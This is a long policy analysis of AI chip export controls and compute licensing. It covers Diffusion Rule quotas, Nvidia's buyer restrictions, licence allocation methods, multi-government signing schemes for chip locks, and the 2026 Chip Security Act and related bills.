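An American cloud company with 2 million H100-equivalents would have had to keep at least 1 million in the United States and at least 1.5 million in Tier 1 overall. It could have put the remaining 500,000 in Tier 2 countries, but no more than 140,000 in any one, so it would have needed at least four countries to use its full allowance. The 140,000 it could have put in Malaysia would have been nearly three times the basic quota that all buyers with ordinary licences shared. A competitor with 100,000 H100-equivalents and the same approval could have put only 7,000 there.

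The national quotas were not adjusted for population. India, with over 1.4 billion people, got the same basic quota as Singapore, with about 6 million. Each quota also covered fewer chips as chips became more powerful. Patel and colleagues calculate that one quota would have covered about 13,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, an investment of around $1 billion. The same quota would have covered about 5,600 Rubin GPUs, or 78 racks, at a TPP of 140,000 per GPU.

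### Did it favour the largest American firms?

Patel and colleagues say Microsoft, Amazon and Google had bent the rule to their own advantage, which they call "regulatory capture". They expected the three companies to get worldwide approval easily, since the companies already kept well over half of their computing power in the United States. A new cloud company in a Tier 2 country would have had to compete for the national quota or apply for approval itself. Approval involved 19 certification and policy requirements and the US departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy.

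Lennart Heim of RAND gives a less sinister explanation in ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, a podcast from January 2025. Some countries in the Middle East and Central Asia already needed a licence for every shipment. A single worldwide approval would have replaced many of those licences, and officials, who were short of money, could have concentrated on the largest orders. Heim agrees that the system helped the big American cloud companies, and points out that they were already the ones building data centres around the world.

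The companies' reactions complicate the charge of capture. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule sent 120 countries the message that they couldn't necessarily count on American AI, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Nvidia and AMD opposed the rule. The European Commission did too, because the rule put some EU members in the second tier. A company can gain an advantage over competitors from a rule that also loses it customers. The percentages show that the rule would have favoured large American firms, but they don't prove that those firms wrote it.

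The rule also left more room for national champions than its critics tended to admit. An operator approved for one country could eventually have held 320,000 H100-equivalents there. An American company with worldwide approval would have needed about 4.6 million in total for its 7% allowance to reach that number. However, Patel and colleagues thought single-country approvals would probably depend on an agreement between the US and the country concerned.

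Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant who spoke on the same podcast, links the rule to the industry's lukewarm response when BIS asked about on-chip controls in October 2023. Without those controls, he says, officials could learn where the chips were going only through a scheme like this one, with its quotas and approvals.

### Twenty-two months on the books

The Trump administration announced two days before the May 2025 compliance date that it would not enforce the rule. BIS called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised something much simpler, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* records. But the text stayed in the regulations until BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026, and until then companies had to decide how much of it to follow, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO to decide whether the press release announcing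 the change was itself a rule.

The Diffusion Rule had moved an older licence requirement, for companies with a Chinese parent, to a different part of the regulations. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that after BIS stopped enforcing the new rule, exporters asked whether the old requirement still applied, which it did. No company ever had to comply with the quotas, so there is no evidence of how well they would have worked.

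The administration tried individual deals instead. Nvidia and the chip maker Cerebras received licences to supply Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* in Tom's Hardware. The licences reportedly required a dollar of investment in American AI infrastructure for every dollar spent in those two countries.

A draft rule from February 2026 would have made this approach depend on the size of the order. Orders of up to 1,000 GB300s would have had quick approval. Larger ones would have needed permission to apply and an agreement to accept American inspectors. A company that wanted 200,000 or more in one country would have needed its government to negotiate with Washington, and would have had to invest in the United States. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft in March.

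### Allocation by the seller

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had more than halved the number of Asian customers allowed to buy its AI chips, by drawing up a "white list" of those that had passed stricter checks (summarised in the Business Times' *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown*). Nvidia's staff visit customers' data centres, verify contracts and interview the people who will use the chips. The Commerce Department reportedly provides oversight and political backing, so the list is partly a government measure that a private company carries out.

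On 3 November the Financial Times reported that cloud companies must also sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers, according to The Standard's *Nvidia orders data centre clients to reduce China exposure, FT reports* (2026). Nvidia's sales teams passed this on by word of mouth and the company issued no written notice. Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure* adds that the condition covers only future contracts and that Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it. Reuters could not immediately verify either Financial Times report.

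The basic terms are unclear. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the 51% as a share of revenue, which could differ from a share of services if Chinese customers pay higher prices. World Journal's *Nvidia被指要夥伴「去中化」 中企客戶比重不能逾半* cites a report in The Information that the condition is guidance and not yet binding. A Singapore firm quoted in the same article says that it is hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States and that strict enforcement would certainly hurt business.

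Nvidia's condition and the November rule can also produce opposite results. A cloud company with 10,000 H100s that rents 4,000 to Chinese firms would meet Nvidia's condition but exceed the government's threshold of 12 million TPP. A company with 1,000 H100s that rents 60 each to ten Chinese start-ups would fail Nvidia's condition, although the 600 rented chips total only about 9.5 million TPP.

A seller can act faster than a regulator. CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia* (2026) describes a late-November report that Nvidia had stopped deliveries to the region, a week after the new rule took effect. But a customer left off Nvidia's list has no published criteria to meet and no obvious right of appeal. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in which customers get chips, because it has invested in some of the cloud companies that buy them.

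Scarcity makes each approval valuable. World Journal reports that a system of Nvidia's B300 chips sold for about $600,000 on the international market and $2.8 million in China in October. A company on the white list willing to break the rules could make $2.2 million by reselling one system. Any method of rationing creates such a gap, and methods differ in who gets the money.

### Dividing a fixed total

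A licensing scheme needs a method of allocation only if it limits the total. Driving licences go to everyone who passes the test, but a city that allows only 1,000 taxis has to choose among the drivers. Under most proposals, chip or cluster licences would, like driving licences, go to every applicant who qualifies. But a government that wanted to slow AI development, or to limit how much computing power went abroad, would have to ration.

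In an invented example, a government will license 100,000 additional H100-equivalents this year, and four organisations apply, including a start-up and a university. The start-up values the licences most because it has a promising model and too few chips. The university has little money.

| Applicant | Chips now | Wants | Would pay per licence | By past holdings | By auction | By equal quota | Case by case |
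|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud | 700,000 | 80,000 | $6,000 | 70,000 | 60,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| Second cloud | 200,000 | 60,000 | $4,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Start-up | 90,000 | 40,000 | $8,000 | 9,000 | 40,000 | 25,000 | 0 |
| University | 10,000 | 10,000 | $1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 25,000 | 10,000 |

Allocating licences by past holdings is simple and spares existing customers a sudden loss of service. It also keeps market shares fixed, because the large cloud provider owns 70% of the chips both before and after the scheme begins. Companies that expect such a scheme have a reason to buy as many chips as they can before it starts.

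In the auction, every winner pays the lowest successful bid, $6,000. The start-up gets everything it wants, the large cloud takes the rest, and the university gets nothing. The government collects $600 million that would otherwise go to the licence holders. A rich company could also bid to limit a competitor's supply. If the large cloud offered $9,000, it would get 80,000 licences at $8,000 each and leave the start-up with 20,000. It would pay $160 million more than the licences were worth to it, but might accept that to hold back a rival.

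The government could prevent this by limiting each bidder to 40% of the total. The start-up and the large cloud would then get 40,000 each and the second cloud 20,000. The price would fall to $4,000 and the government would collect $400 million, which is $200 million less than it would collect without the limit.

Equal quotas help the smallest applicants, but the university has no use for 15,000 of its licences. The government could let holders sell their licences, as many governments do with permits for carbon emissions. At a market price of $6,000, the university and the second cloud would sell all of theirs to the start-up and the large cloud. The chips would go to the same holders as under the auction, but the university would have $150 million. Equal quotas also reward applicants for posing as several companies, which would gain them nothing under an auction or an allocation by past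 holdings.

Case-by-case approval has no formula, so the last column shows only one possible outcome. In this example, officials refuse the start-up because it rents chips to a company in a restricted country, and approve the university's request in full because its work is harmless. Only this method takes account of what the applicant will do. However, applicants can't predict the decision, and officials could use their wide discretion to reward political friends or extract unrelated concessions.

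The Diffusion Rule combined several of these methods. The 7% limit was based on past holdings, the small-order exemption and national quotas gave equal shares, and approved operators had to pass an individual review. The rule did not use an auction. The 2026 draft would have required the largest buyers to invest, which would have worked somewhat like a price, though the government would not have received the money.

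For a safety scheme, a sensible approach might be to review every applicant's safeguards and then auction licences among those that pass, with a limit on each company's share. A small part of the licences could be set aside for universities. Officials would still have to decide which applicants pass.

### One signature or several

A company can challenge the refusal of a legal licence in court while its chips keep running. Under an operating licence, the chips stop when the last licence file expires, even if the case is still open, so it matters whose signatures the chip requires.

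If there are *n* possible signers and the chip needs signatures from *k* of them, any *k* signers can keep it running. To stop it, enough of them must refuse that fewer than *k* are left, so:

signers needed to stop the chip = *n* − *k* + 1

The number of governments needed to keep chips running and the number needed to stop them always add up to *n* + 1, where *n* is the total number of governments. With three governments they add up to four, so a rule that requires more governments to keep chips running also lets fewer governments stop them.

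The table compares the options in an illustrative case where each government, independently of the others, has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing to sign when the chips should run and a 5% chance of wrongly signing when they should stop.

| Rule | Who can keep chips running | Who can stop them | Chance of a wrongful stop | Chance that chips wrongly keep running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One regulator | that regulator | that regulator | 5% | 5% |
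| Any one of three | any one | all three together | 0.01% | 14% |
| Two of three | any two | any two | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three | all three together | any one | 14% | 0.01% |

A single regulator is the simplest arrangement, and the one foreign buyers have most reason to fear. The United States has already used access to chips as leverage, as the investment conditions in the Gulf show. So far that leverage has mostly applied to future purchases, but a signing key would extend it to chips that a customer had already bought and installed.

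Agencies within a single government may disagree. BIS credited its November rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, and WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. Control of a national key could similarly pass from one department to another without a change in the law.

Letting any one of several governments sign licences would reassure those buyers. The Brazilian bank that feared an American refusal could get its licences from Brazil. But the controls would be only as strict as those of the most lenient government. A smuggler would need only one friendly government, and a dangerous developer could move its application to the most lenient regulator.

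Two of three does best in the table only because the governments there make mistakes independently. If two of them are close allies, they will often decide the same way, and the third will have no influence. Petrie's licence names a particular chip, so the two allies could also renew their own companies' licences and refuse the third country's. Few governments would put their data centres under a system that two rivals could use this way.

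Requiring all three governments to sign would protect each from the other two using a dangerous system without its consent, but it would also give each a veto over everyone's chips. A government could threaten to withhold its signature in a dispute about tariffs, for example, and the others would have only days or weeks to respond.

Whichever rule governments choose, the chip maker has a key of its own. In Petrie's firmware design, the regulators' public keys sit in software that the manufacturer signs. If the US government could order Nvidia to sign new firmware, it could remove the other governments' keys from any chip that installed the update. Petrie's later design avoids this by building the public key permanently into the circuits, but then nobody could replace it if the matching private key were stolen. Control over signing also matters for a flexHEG, because whoever can sign new rules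 can change what the chips allow.

### Buterin's all-or-nothing signature

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggests in *d/acc: one year later*, a January 2025 essay, that industrial AI hardware should run only if it receives a signature each week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would be the same for every device, so the signers could not single anyone out by keeping some chips running and not others.

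Buterin's proposal would aim to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two if AI seemed about to cause a catastrophe, to give people time to prepare. Consumer hardware would be exempt. He presented this as a stronger measure to consider if making companies legally liable for harm proved insufficient.

The signers might still cheat by producing a signature in secret and giving it only to their friends. Buterin therefore suggests that the chips could also require cryptographic proof that the signature had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that nobody can alter unnoticed. Anyone could then copy the signature and use it on their own chips.

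A shared signature would need a different licence file from Petrie's, with a date or a weekly number in place of the chip's identity. If the file used only numbers, a chip that had spent a year in a warehouse could work through the 52 signatures it had missed and run for a year after other chips had stopped. To prevent this, each chip would need a clock that its owner couldn't reset.

Buterin's proposal protects well against a government that wants to cripple a rival, because the weekly signature covers every chip, and withholding it would shut down the government's own companies too. But this also makes the lock useless against smuggling, since stolen chips would keep running along with all the others. A regulator also couldn't cut off a single company that used its chips for cyberattacks. The scheme therefore suits supporters of a global pause but offers almost nothing to those who want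 to enforce export controls.

A halt would also affect countries unequally, even though it would formally apply to all of them in the same way. American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so they would lose the most. A country with few licensed chips, or with a large supply of unlocked ones from Huawei, might gain from a halt. If it had influence over one of the three bodies, it could cause a halt by persuading that body not to sign.

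### Concentrated power or deadlock

People who fear concentrated power want many signers, while people who fear deadlock want few, or want any one signature to be enough. The United Nations Security Council shows the risk of deadlock, since any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. A deadlocked Council usually leaves things as they are, but if signers can't agree to renew an expiring licence, the chips stop working.

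Licence approvals could stop even without a dispute over them. The US government shut down for 43 days in late 2025 because Congress had not passed a budget. If approvals had stopped for that long, a company with four of Petrie's 6.8-day licences for each chip would have run out after 27 days. Automatic renewal would avoid this as long as somebody maintained the servers. OpenAI alone has about a billion users, according to Epoch AI, so people would notice an accidental stop almost immediately.

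Governments could reverse the default, so that chips ran unless enough signers ordered a halt. Disagreement would then not harm ordinary users. But a stop order might never reach a hidden chip, which is why Petrie chose expiring licences. Longer licences are a compromise. If each lasted three months, governments would have time to settle most disputes, but smugglers could keep using their chips for up to three months after a refusal.

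Deadlock is probably the easier of the two dangers to limit. Governments can agree in advance on longer licences, substitute signers or a reduced speed at which chips may keep running during a dispute. Concentrated power is harder to correct afterwards, because a government that can switch off its rivals' computers has little reason to give up that ability. This is a reason to require at least two signers who are not close allies for any lock on chips abroad, even though renewals would be slower.

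Governments might also use separate keys for separate powers. A national regulator could renew licences for chips in its own territory and refuse them for chips it knew were stolen, while an international group with Buterin's shared signature could order a general halt. Each chip would need both signatures to run, so the international group could halt chips that a national regulator wanted to keep running, but it could not keep chips running if the regulator refused to renew their licences.

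## Whether a mandatory scheme can pass

As of 4 December 2026, Congress was close to requiring security checks on exported AI chips, but not an operating licence. Leaders in both chambers had agreed to add three chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets American military policy. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last person who had to agree, and he did so on 3 December, according to the journalist Maggie Eastland. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it.

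Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century, so a bill attached to one is far more likely to become law than a bill on its own. The Chip Security Act would require evidence that exported chips have not gone to prohibited countries. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of the most powerful chips to China and some other countries, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines. As Eastland describes them, none of these bills would make a chip stop working when a licence expires.

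### How the Chip Security Act changed

Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced chip before export. It also required the department to study how to check what a chip was calculating and how to change the way a chip worked if someone had acquired it illegally. Studying the second question could have led to something like an operating licence.

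The bill soon became more flexible. By July 2025, a substitute draft in the House counted on-site audits and company certifications as security mechanisms, so a chip might not have to report its location. In August the sponsor, Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered the bill as an amendment to that year's defence act (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, 2025), but it did not become law.

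The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*), although the Semiconductor Industry Association had publicly opposed the bill three weeks earlier. In June, Huizenga offered another version as an amendment to the House defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The June version is not the final text, but the final text may well be similar, since Eastland's sources say the three bills changed little in the negotiations.

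The table compares the deadlines in the original bill with those in the June text. The last column assumes that the president signs the defence act on 20 December 2026.

| Step | May 2025 | June 2026 | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce tells Congress which mechanisms it will propose | no such step | 210 days | 18 July 2027 |
| Commerce publishes draft regulations | no such step | 270 days | 16 September 2027 |
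| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | 20 December 2027 |
| Commerce finishes studying stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | 20 December 2028 |
| Stronger mechanisms become compulsory | within 2 more years, if Commerce finds any appropriate | within 2 more years, if Commerce chooses | 20 December 2030 |

Commerce could act before these deadlines, and *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) urges Americans to press it to. Rehman, who campaigns for a pause in AI development and disclaims any legal expertise, assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. That is plausible, but the bill's wording does not prove it. The extra time also allows for public consultation, which the original bill did not require.

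Other changes involve only a few words. The original required Commerce to mandate any stronger mechanisms it found appropriate ("shall"), while the June text permits it to ("may"). The March version, as Rehman quotes it, required companies to tell BIS when a check failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be. The June text only allows Commerce to impose that duty. It also leaves out the two studies, one on checking a chip's calculations and one on changing how illegally acquired chips work.

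### What a company would have to do

Suppose a supplier sends 1,000 H100s to a data centre in Malaysia. Under the June text, Commerce could accept any of four kinds of evidence that the chips are still in permitted hands:

- periodic audits or stock counts at the approved site;
- periodic confirmation by an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
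- location checks that time a chip's replies to a trusted server, using software or firmware;
- any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chips.

An American cloud company could use the second method if it kept continuous, secure control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal. A Malaysian company might instead have to admit auditors or install location software. Commerce may set different requirements by region and company, so owners of identical chips could have different duties. The largest American cloud companies would probably find it easiest to comply, as under the AI Diffusion Rule.

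Rehman objects that the bill requires "periodic" inspections rather than random ones, which could give owners time to move incriminating equipment. The alleged use of dummy servers in the Super Micro case gives this objection some weight. The word "periodic" doesn't rule out unannounced visits, so Commerce could solve much of the problem by requiring them in its regulations.

Commerce could also keep a register of exported chips, listing each chip's location and current user, and require designers, sellers and others in the supply chain to provide the information. Rehman wants the register to be compulsory because it could later help inspectors verify an international treaty. It would also make a later licensing scheme easier to run, since a regulator needs to know who has the chips before it can ask them to apply for licences.

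The requirement would apply when a company exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip that stayed with the same owner for the same purpose would not need a new mechanism, although Commerce could still check where it was. BIS's reading of "transfer" in the November remote-access rule might widen the requirement. If renting chips to a Chinese company counts as a transfer, an operator that signs such a customer could have to add the mechanism to chips it bought years ago.

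### Whether officials could switch chips off

The June text states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing stops or slows a chip outside an approved area.) It also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. It excludes chips in the United States and products neither designed nor marketed for AI data centres.

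The June text does not direct officials to require operating licences, but it preserves BIS's other enforcement powers, so a future administration might argue that it can make an operating licence a condition of certain export licences. An objecting company could point out that the bill defines security mechanisms by whether they show that a chip has stayed out of prohibited countries. An operating licence limits how long a chip runs and does not by itself show where the chip is.

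This partly settles the disagreement over whether the bill leads to kill switches. Since May 2025, Congress has moved away from them by dropping the study of how to change illegally acquired chips and adding the new wording. Supporters of operating licences would still gain from the bill, because it would establish that a chip's security can be a condition of exporting it. Requiring a lock would take a further law or an ambitious reading of this one.

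The bill also lets Commerce waive the requirements, but only if it finds all of the following:

- the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness;
- they are inconsistent with national security interests;
- existing export powers have not been enough to deal with a large supply of foreign chips that the law does not cover.

Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. An administration that disliked the law could weaken it more easily through the main requirement, which applies only as far as it is consistent with Commerce's own recommendations. The March version required reliable checks "to the maximum extent practicable". Under the June wording, Commerce could recommend an annual stock count for most countries and still comply.

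### The GAIN AI Act and the AI Overwatch Act

Support from both parties is not always enough to pass a bill. An earlier bill with such support, the GAIN AI Act, would have given American companies the chance to buy AI chips before manufacturers sold them to China. Negotiators removed it from the previous defence act in December 2025, after a lobbying effort that, according to Eastland, Nvidia led and the White House backed. The bill's champion, the Republican senator Jim Banks, told Jensen Huang at the December 2026 hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose it.

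Huang met President Trump and Republican senators on 3 December 2025 to lobby for chip sales to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia’s CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). The next day, six senators from both parties who opposed the sales responded with another bill, the SAFE Chips Act. For 30 months, it would have made officials reject licences for any chips more powerful than those already permitted, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025).

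The AI Overwatch Act has got further with a similar aim. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting "present". According to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, the bill sets two thresholds for a chip's processing power. Chips above the lower threshold would need an export licence, which Congress could block, and chips above the higher one could not go to countries of concern.

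In practice the lower tier would cover the H200, which the administration had just decided to let Nvidia sell to China. The upper tier would cover the newer Blackwell chips. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, said the bill would keep Blackwell chips out of China for at least two years, though he wished it also banned the H200. According to Eastland, the minimum ban had fallen to 18 months by December. If the ban began on 20 December 2026, Congress or the administration would have to revisit it around June 2028.

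| Bill | Main effect | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | American buyers get first choice of chips | negotiators removed it from the previous defence act |
| AI Overwatch Act | no Blackwell-class chips for China for at least 18 months | due to go into the defence act |
| Chip Security Act | companies must show that exported chips have not gone astray | due to go into the defence act |
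| Match Act | tighter limits on chip-making machines for China | due to go into the defence act |

The Match Act matters to compute licensing because any American scheme would leave out Chinese chips, and China's chip makers still depend partly on foreign machines, including ASML's. An earlier version of the bill would have banned companies from servicing restricted machines in China. Negotiators have softened it so that companies can seek American permission to do this work. The United States would also negotiate with its allies before applying the controls to foreign companies.

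Another bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would pay whistleblowers who report export violations a share of the resulting fines. It would require no change to the hardware and no new licence. It is not one of the three bills that leaders agreed to attach to the defence act, although it could help enforce all of them.

### Smuggling and Nvidia's loss of influence

Between the two defence acts, Nvidia lost much of its credibility in Congress. Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after the White House intervened, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). He had admitted to a relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for smuggling chips. Within three weeks of his resignation, committees in both chambers were questioning him.

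Few of the accusations are proven. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. American officials accuse the former Megaspeed executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*. The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas, but an anonymous source familiar with the investigations told NPR, in a report carried by KIOS, that investigators do not view Nvidia as a target.

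Huang's testimony is firmer evidence on some points. He acknowledged the smuggling but denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to anyone it believed was diverting them. He also testified that Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025. Five months later, Huang told Bloomberg that the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. According to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying, and he replied that his statements had been truthful. Huang said he couldn't recall when he had learned about the listing.

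The controversy probably did not create the support for these bills, because the two committee votes took place in January and March, long before Huang resigned. The controversy may have helped the bills survive the final negotiations, the stage at which the GAIN AI Act failed a year earlier. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, cited Huang's reinstatement as a reason for Congress to act (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). At the hearing, Scott told anyone looking for bipartisanship that "you have found one" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

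The bills also cost Nvidia less than they would have a year earlier. The company has stopped selling H200s to China and tells investors to expect no revenue from the country, although it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October. Its decision to require Fleet Intelligence at foreign neoclouds made it harder to argue that tracking was impossible. Huang told senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and called for a partnership with the government. The industry may accept part of a mandate and still lobby over the regulations during the year of consultations that the Chip Security Act provides.

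### The president's discretion

The White House has opposed limits on its own power more consistently than it has opposed export controls. In January 2026 David Sacks, then its AI adviser, endorsed a social media post complaining that the AI Overwatch Act would restrict the president's power over chip exports. Brian Mast, the Republican who sponsored the bill, replied that it supported what Trump was already doing. Mast also said he had based some of the committee's version on technical advice from the administration, according to Roll Call.

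Trump's choices show why some legislators want firmer rules. In August 2025 the White House announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips in China if the government received 15% of the revenue. A few months later Trump said he would allow H200 sales, with 25% going to the United States. A future president could make different deals or none. But Trump agrees with the bill on the most advanced chips, since he has repeatedly said China should not be able to buy Blackwell or Vera Rubin chips.

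That agreement may be why the AI Overwatch Act has survived. The GAIN AI Act would have required American companies to serve certain customers first, whereas the upper tier of the Overwatch Act mostly turns an existing policy into law. The administration loses little by accepting it while Trump holds the same view.

The bill would constrain the president much less in the lower tier. As introduced, it would require Commerce to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could block one by passing a joint resolution. But the president can veto a joint resolution, and Congress needs two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to override the veto. If every member voted, that would be 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

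Mast compares this procedure to Congress's review of foreign arms sales. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions to stop arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed all three and the Senate failed to override him. That precedent suggests Congress would struggle to block a licence the president supported. The review would still force an administration to defend each licence in public, and the delay alone might discourage some applications.

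Darrell Issa, a California Republican who voted "present" on the bill, said that "Congress is not a good regulator" and suggested moving the review to the start of the application process so that it would not hold up production. His objection would be much stronger against a scheme with thousands of applicants. Congress could examine a few large sales to China each year, but it could hardly vote on which American companies may run which clusters.

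The president could also veto the whole defence act. Trump vetoed the 2020 act that December, over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode him within days. A veto would be a risky way to stop the chip bills. It would be easier to ask negotiators for changes before they release the text, or to implement the law slowly afterwards.

If the defence act fails, supporters will have to reintroduce the bills in the new Congress. The bills' prospects in the Senate would probably be no worse, because Democrats are due to take the majority there. Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, supports all three bills.

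### Whether BIS could manage

The Chip Security Act would cost the government little. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that BIS would need the equivalent of 10 more full-time employees. At an average of $240,000 each a year, they would cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The estimate applies to the version the committee approved in March.

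Those 10 people would write the regulations, process licence applications, look for exporters who had not applied and prepare reports for Congress. They could do this only if companies carried out most of the daily checks. If BIS had to inspect thousands of data centres itself, the estimate would be far too low. Congress would also have to provide the money separately.

A broader licensing scheme would need more staff, but not necessarily a huge agency. In an invented example, 2,000 companies need an operating licence, each applies four times a year and an official spends 10 hours on each application:

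2,000 × 4 × 10 = 80,000 hours a year

If each official worked 1,800 hours a year, the government would need about 44 of them. At the Budget Office's figure of $240,000 each, they would cost about $10.7 million a year. Complicated ownership could easily make each review take 50 hours, which would raise the cost to more than $50 million. Even so, the salaries would be small compared with the value of the chips.

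The licensing agency might find it harder to recruit suitable staff than to fund their salaries. Officials would need to understand chip design, cloud contracts and corporate ownership, and AI companies can offer people with those skills far more than the government can. The agency would also need enough staff for its busiest week, because a late renewal could stop chips already in use.

### State laws on a right to compute

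Montana's 2025 "right to compute" law would do little to stop Congress from applying a national licensing scheme there. The law requires state and local governments to show that restrictions on lawful computing are necessary and narrowly tailored to protect public health or safety, but a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law.

The Montana law could matter more if Congress wanted help from the states. The Supreme Court has held that Congress generally cannot order state officials to carry out a federal programme. If inspections depended on state staff, a state with such a law could refuse to take part, and federal inspectors would have to do the work.

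Laws like Montana's also give legislators a simple principle to cite against any licence for owning or using a computer. Export bills largely avoid that argument because they restrict what companies send abroad, and the Chip Security Act does not regulate an American's own computer.

### Why export rules come first

Export rules are easier to get through Congress partly because the licensing system already exists and the government can refuse applications. The Congressional Budget Office therefore doesn't count new conditions on an export licence as a federal "mandate" on private companies. The only mandate it found in the bill was a requirement that some companies outside the licensing system supply information. It expected this to cost less than $214 million a year, the level above which a private mandate counts as large.

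A domestic licence would look quite different in the same accounts because its whole cost would be new. American companies can now buy and run chips at home without this kind of permission. If an operating licence added 1%, or $300, to the price of a $30,000 chip, the extra cost would reach $214 million after about 713,000 chips. That is less than 5% of the H100-equivalents that existed worldwide at the end of 2025. Congress can still pass an expensive mandate, but its supporters have to explain the cost to the companies and voters who would bear it.

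Export bills also target a foreign rival that both parties want to constrain. Scott began the December hearing by describing a race with China to control machine intelligence. A legislator who sees AI this way can support keeping chips from China and oppose slowing American companies. The same national security concern that helps export controls therefore makes domestic licensing harder to pass, unless supporters of licensing can show that an unlicensed American cluster is dangerous too.

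The objection about competition with China would be weaker if China adopted equivalent controls. Without an agreement binding both countries, American companies could complain that a domestic licence burdened them but not their Chinese rivals. The waiver in the Chip Security Act reflects the same worry, because it depends partly on how many foreign chips are outside the American rules. An agreement would also need a way for each side to check the other's chips, which is why Rehman wants the United States to start keeping records now.

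Members of Congress who want to regulate AI at home could also do so without regulating hardware. On 19 November 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act, which she introduced with Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California. Kasanmascheff describes the act as a federal minimum for the safeguards on powerful AI models, with states generally free to enforce laws that protect people at least as well. It would regulate companies through the models they develop, so it would not require chip locks or cluster licences.

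Regulating models directly would affect fewer companies than licensing chips and would probably meet less resistance. It would be less useful against a developer who hid a training run, or against someone who downloaded a model and removed its safeguards. Legislators could later add a reporting duty for large clusters to help regulators find developers who had not come forward. Executive Order 14110 showed that a president could impose such a duty at home, although the order lasted less than 15 months.

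The bill that Bill Foster plans for 2027 would be a far harder test of support for operating licences, because it would require the kind of lock that the Chip Security Act deliberately leaves out. Foster could make it easier to pass by starting with exports to countries where smuggling is common, but the bill would then not cover any chips in the United States. A version that covered American data centres would also need votes from members who support the current bills because they exclude those data centres.
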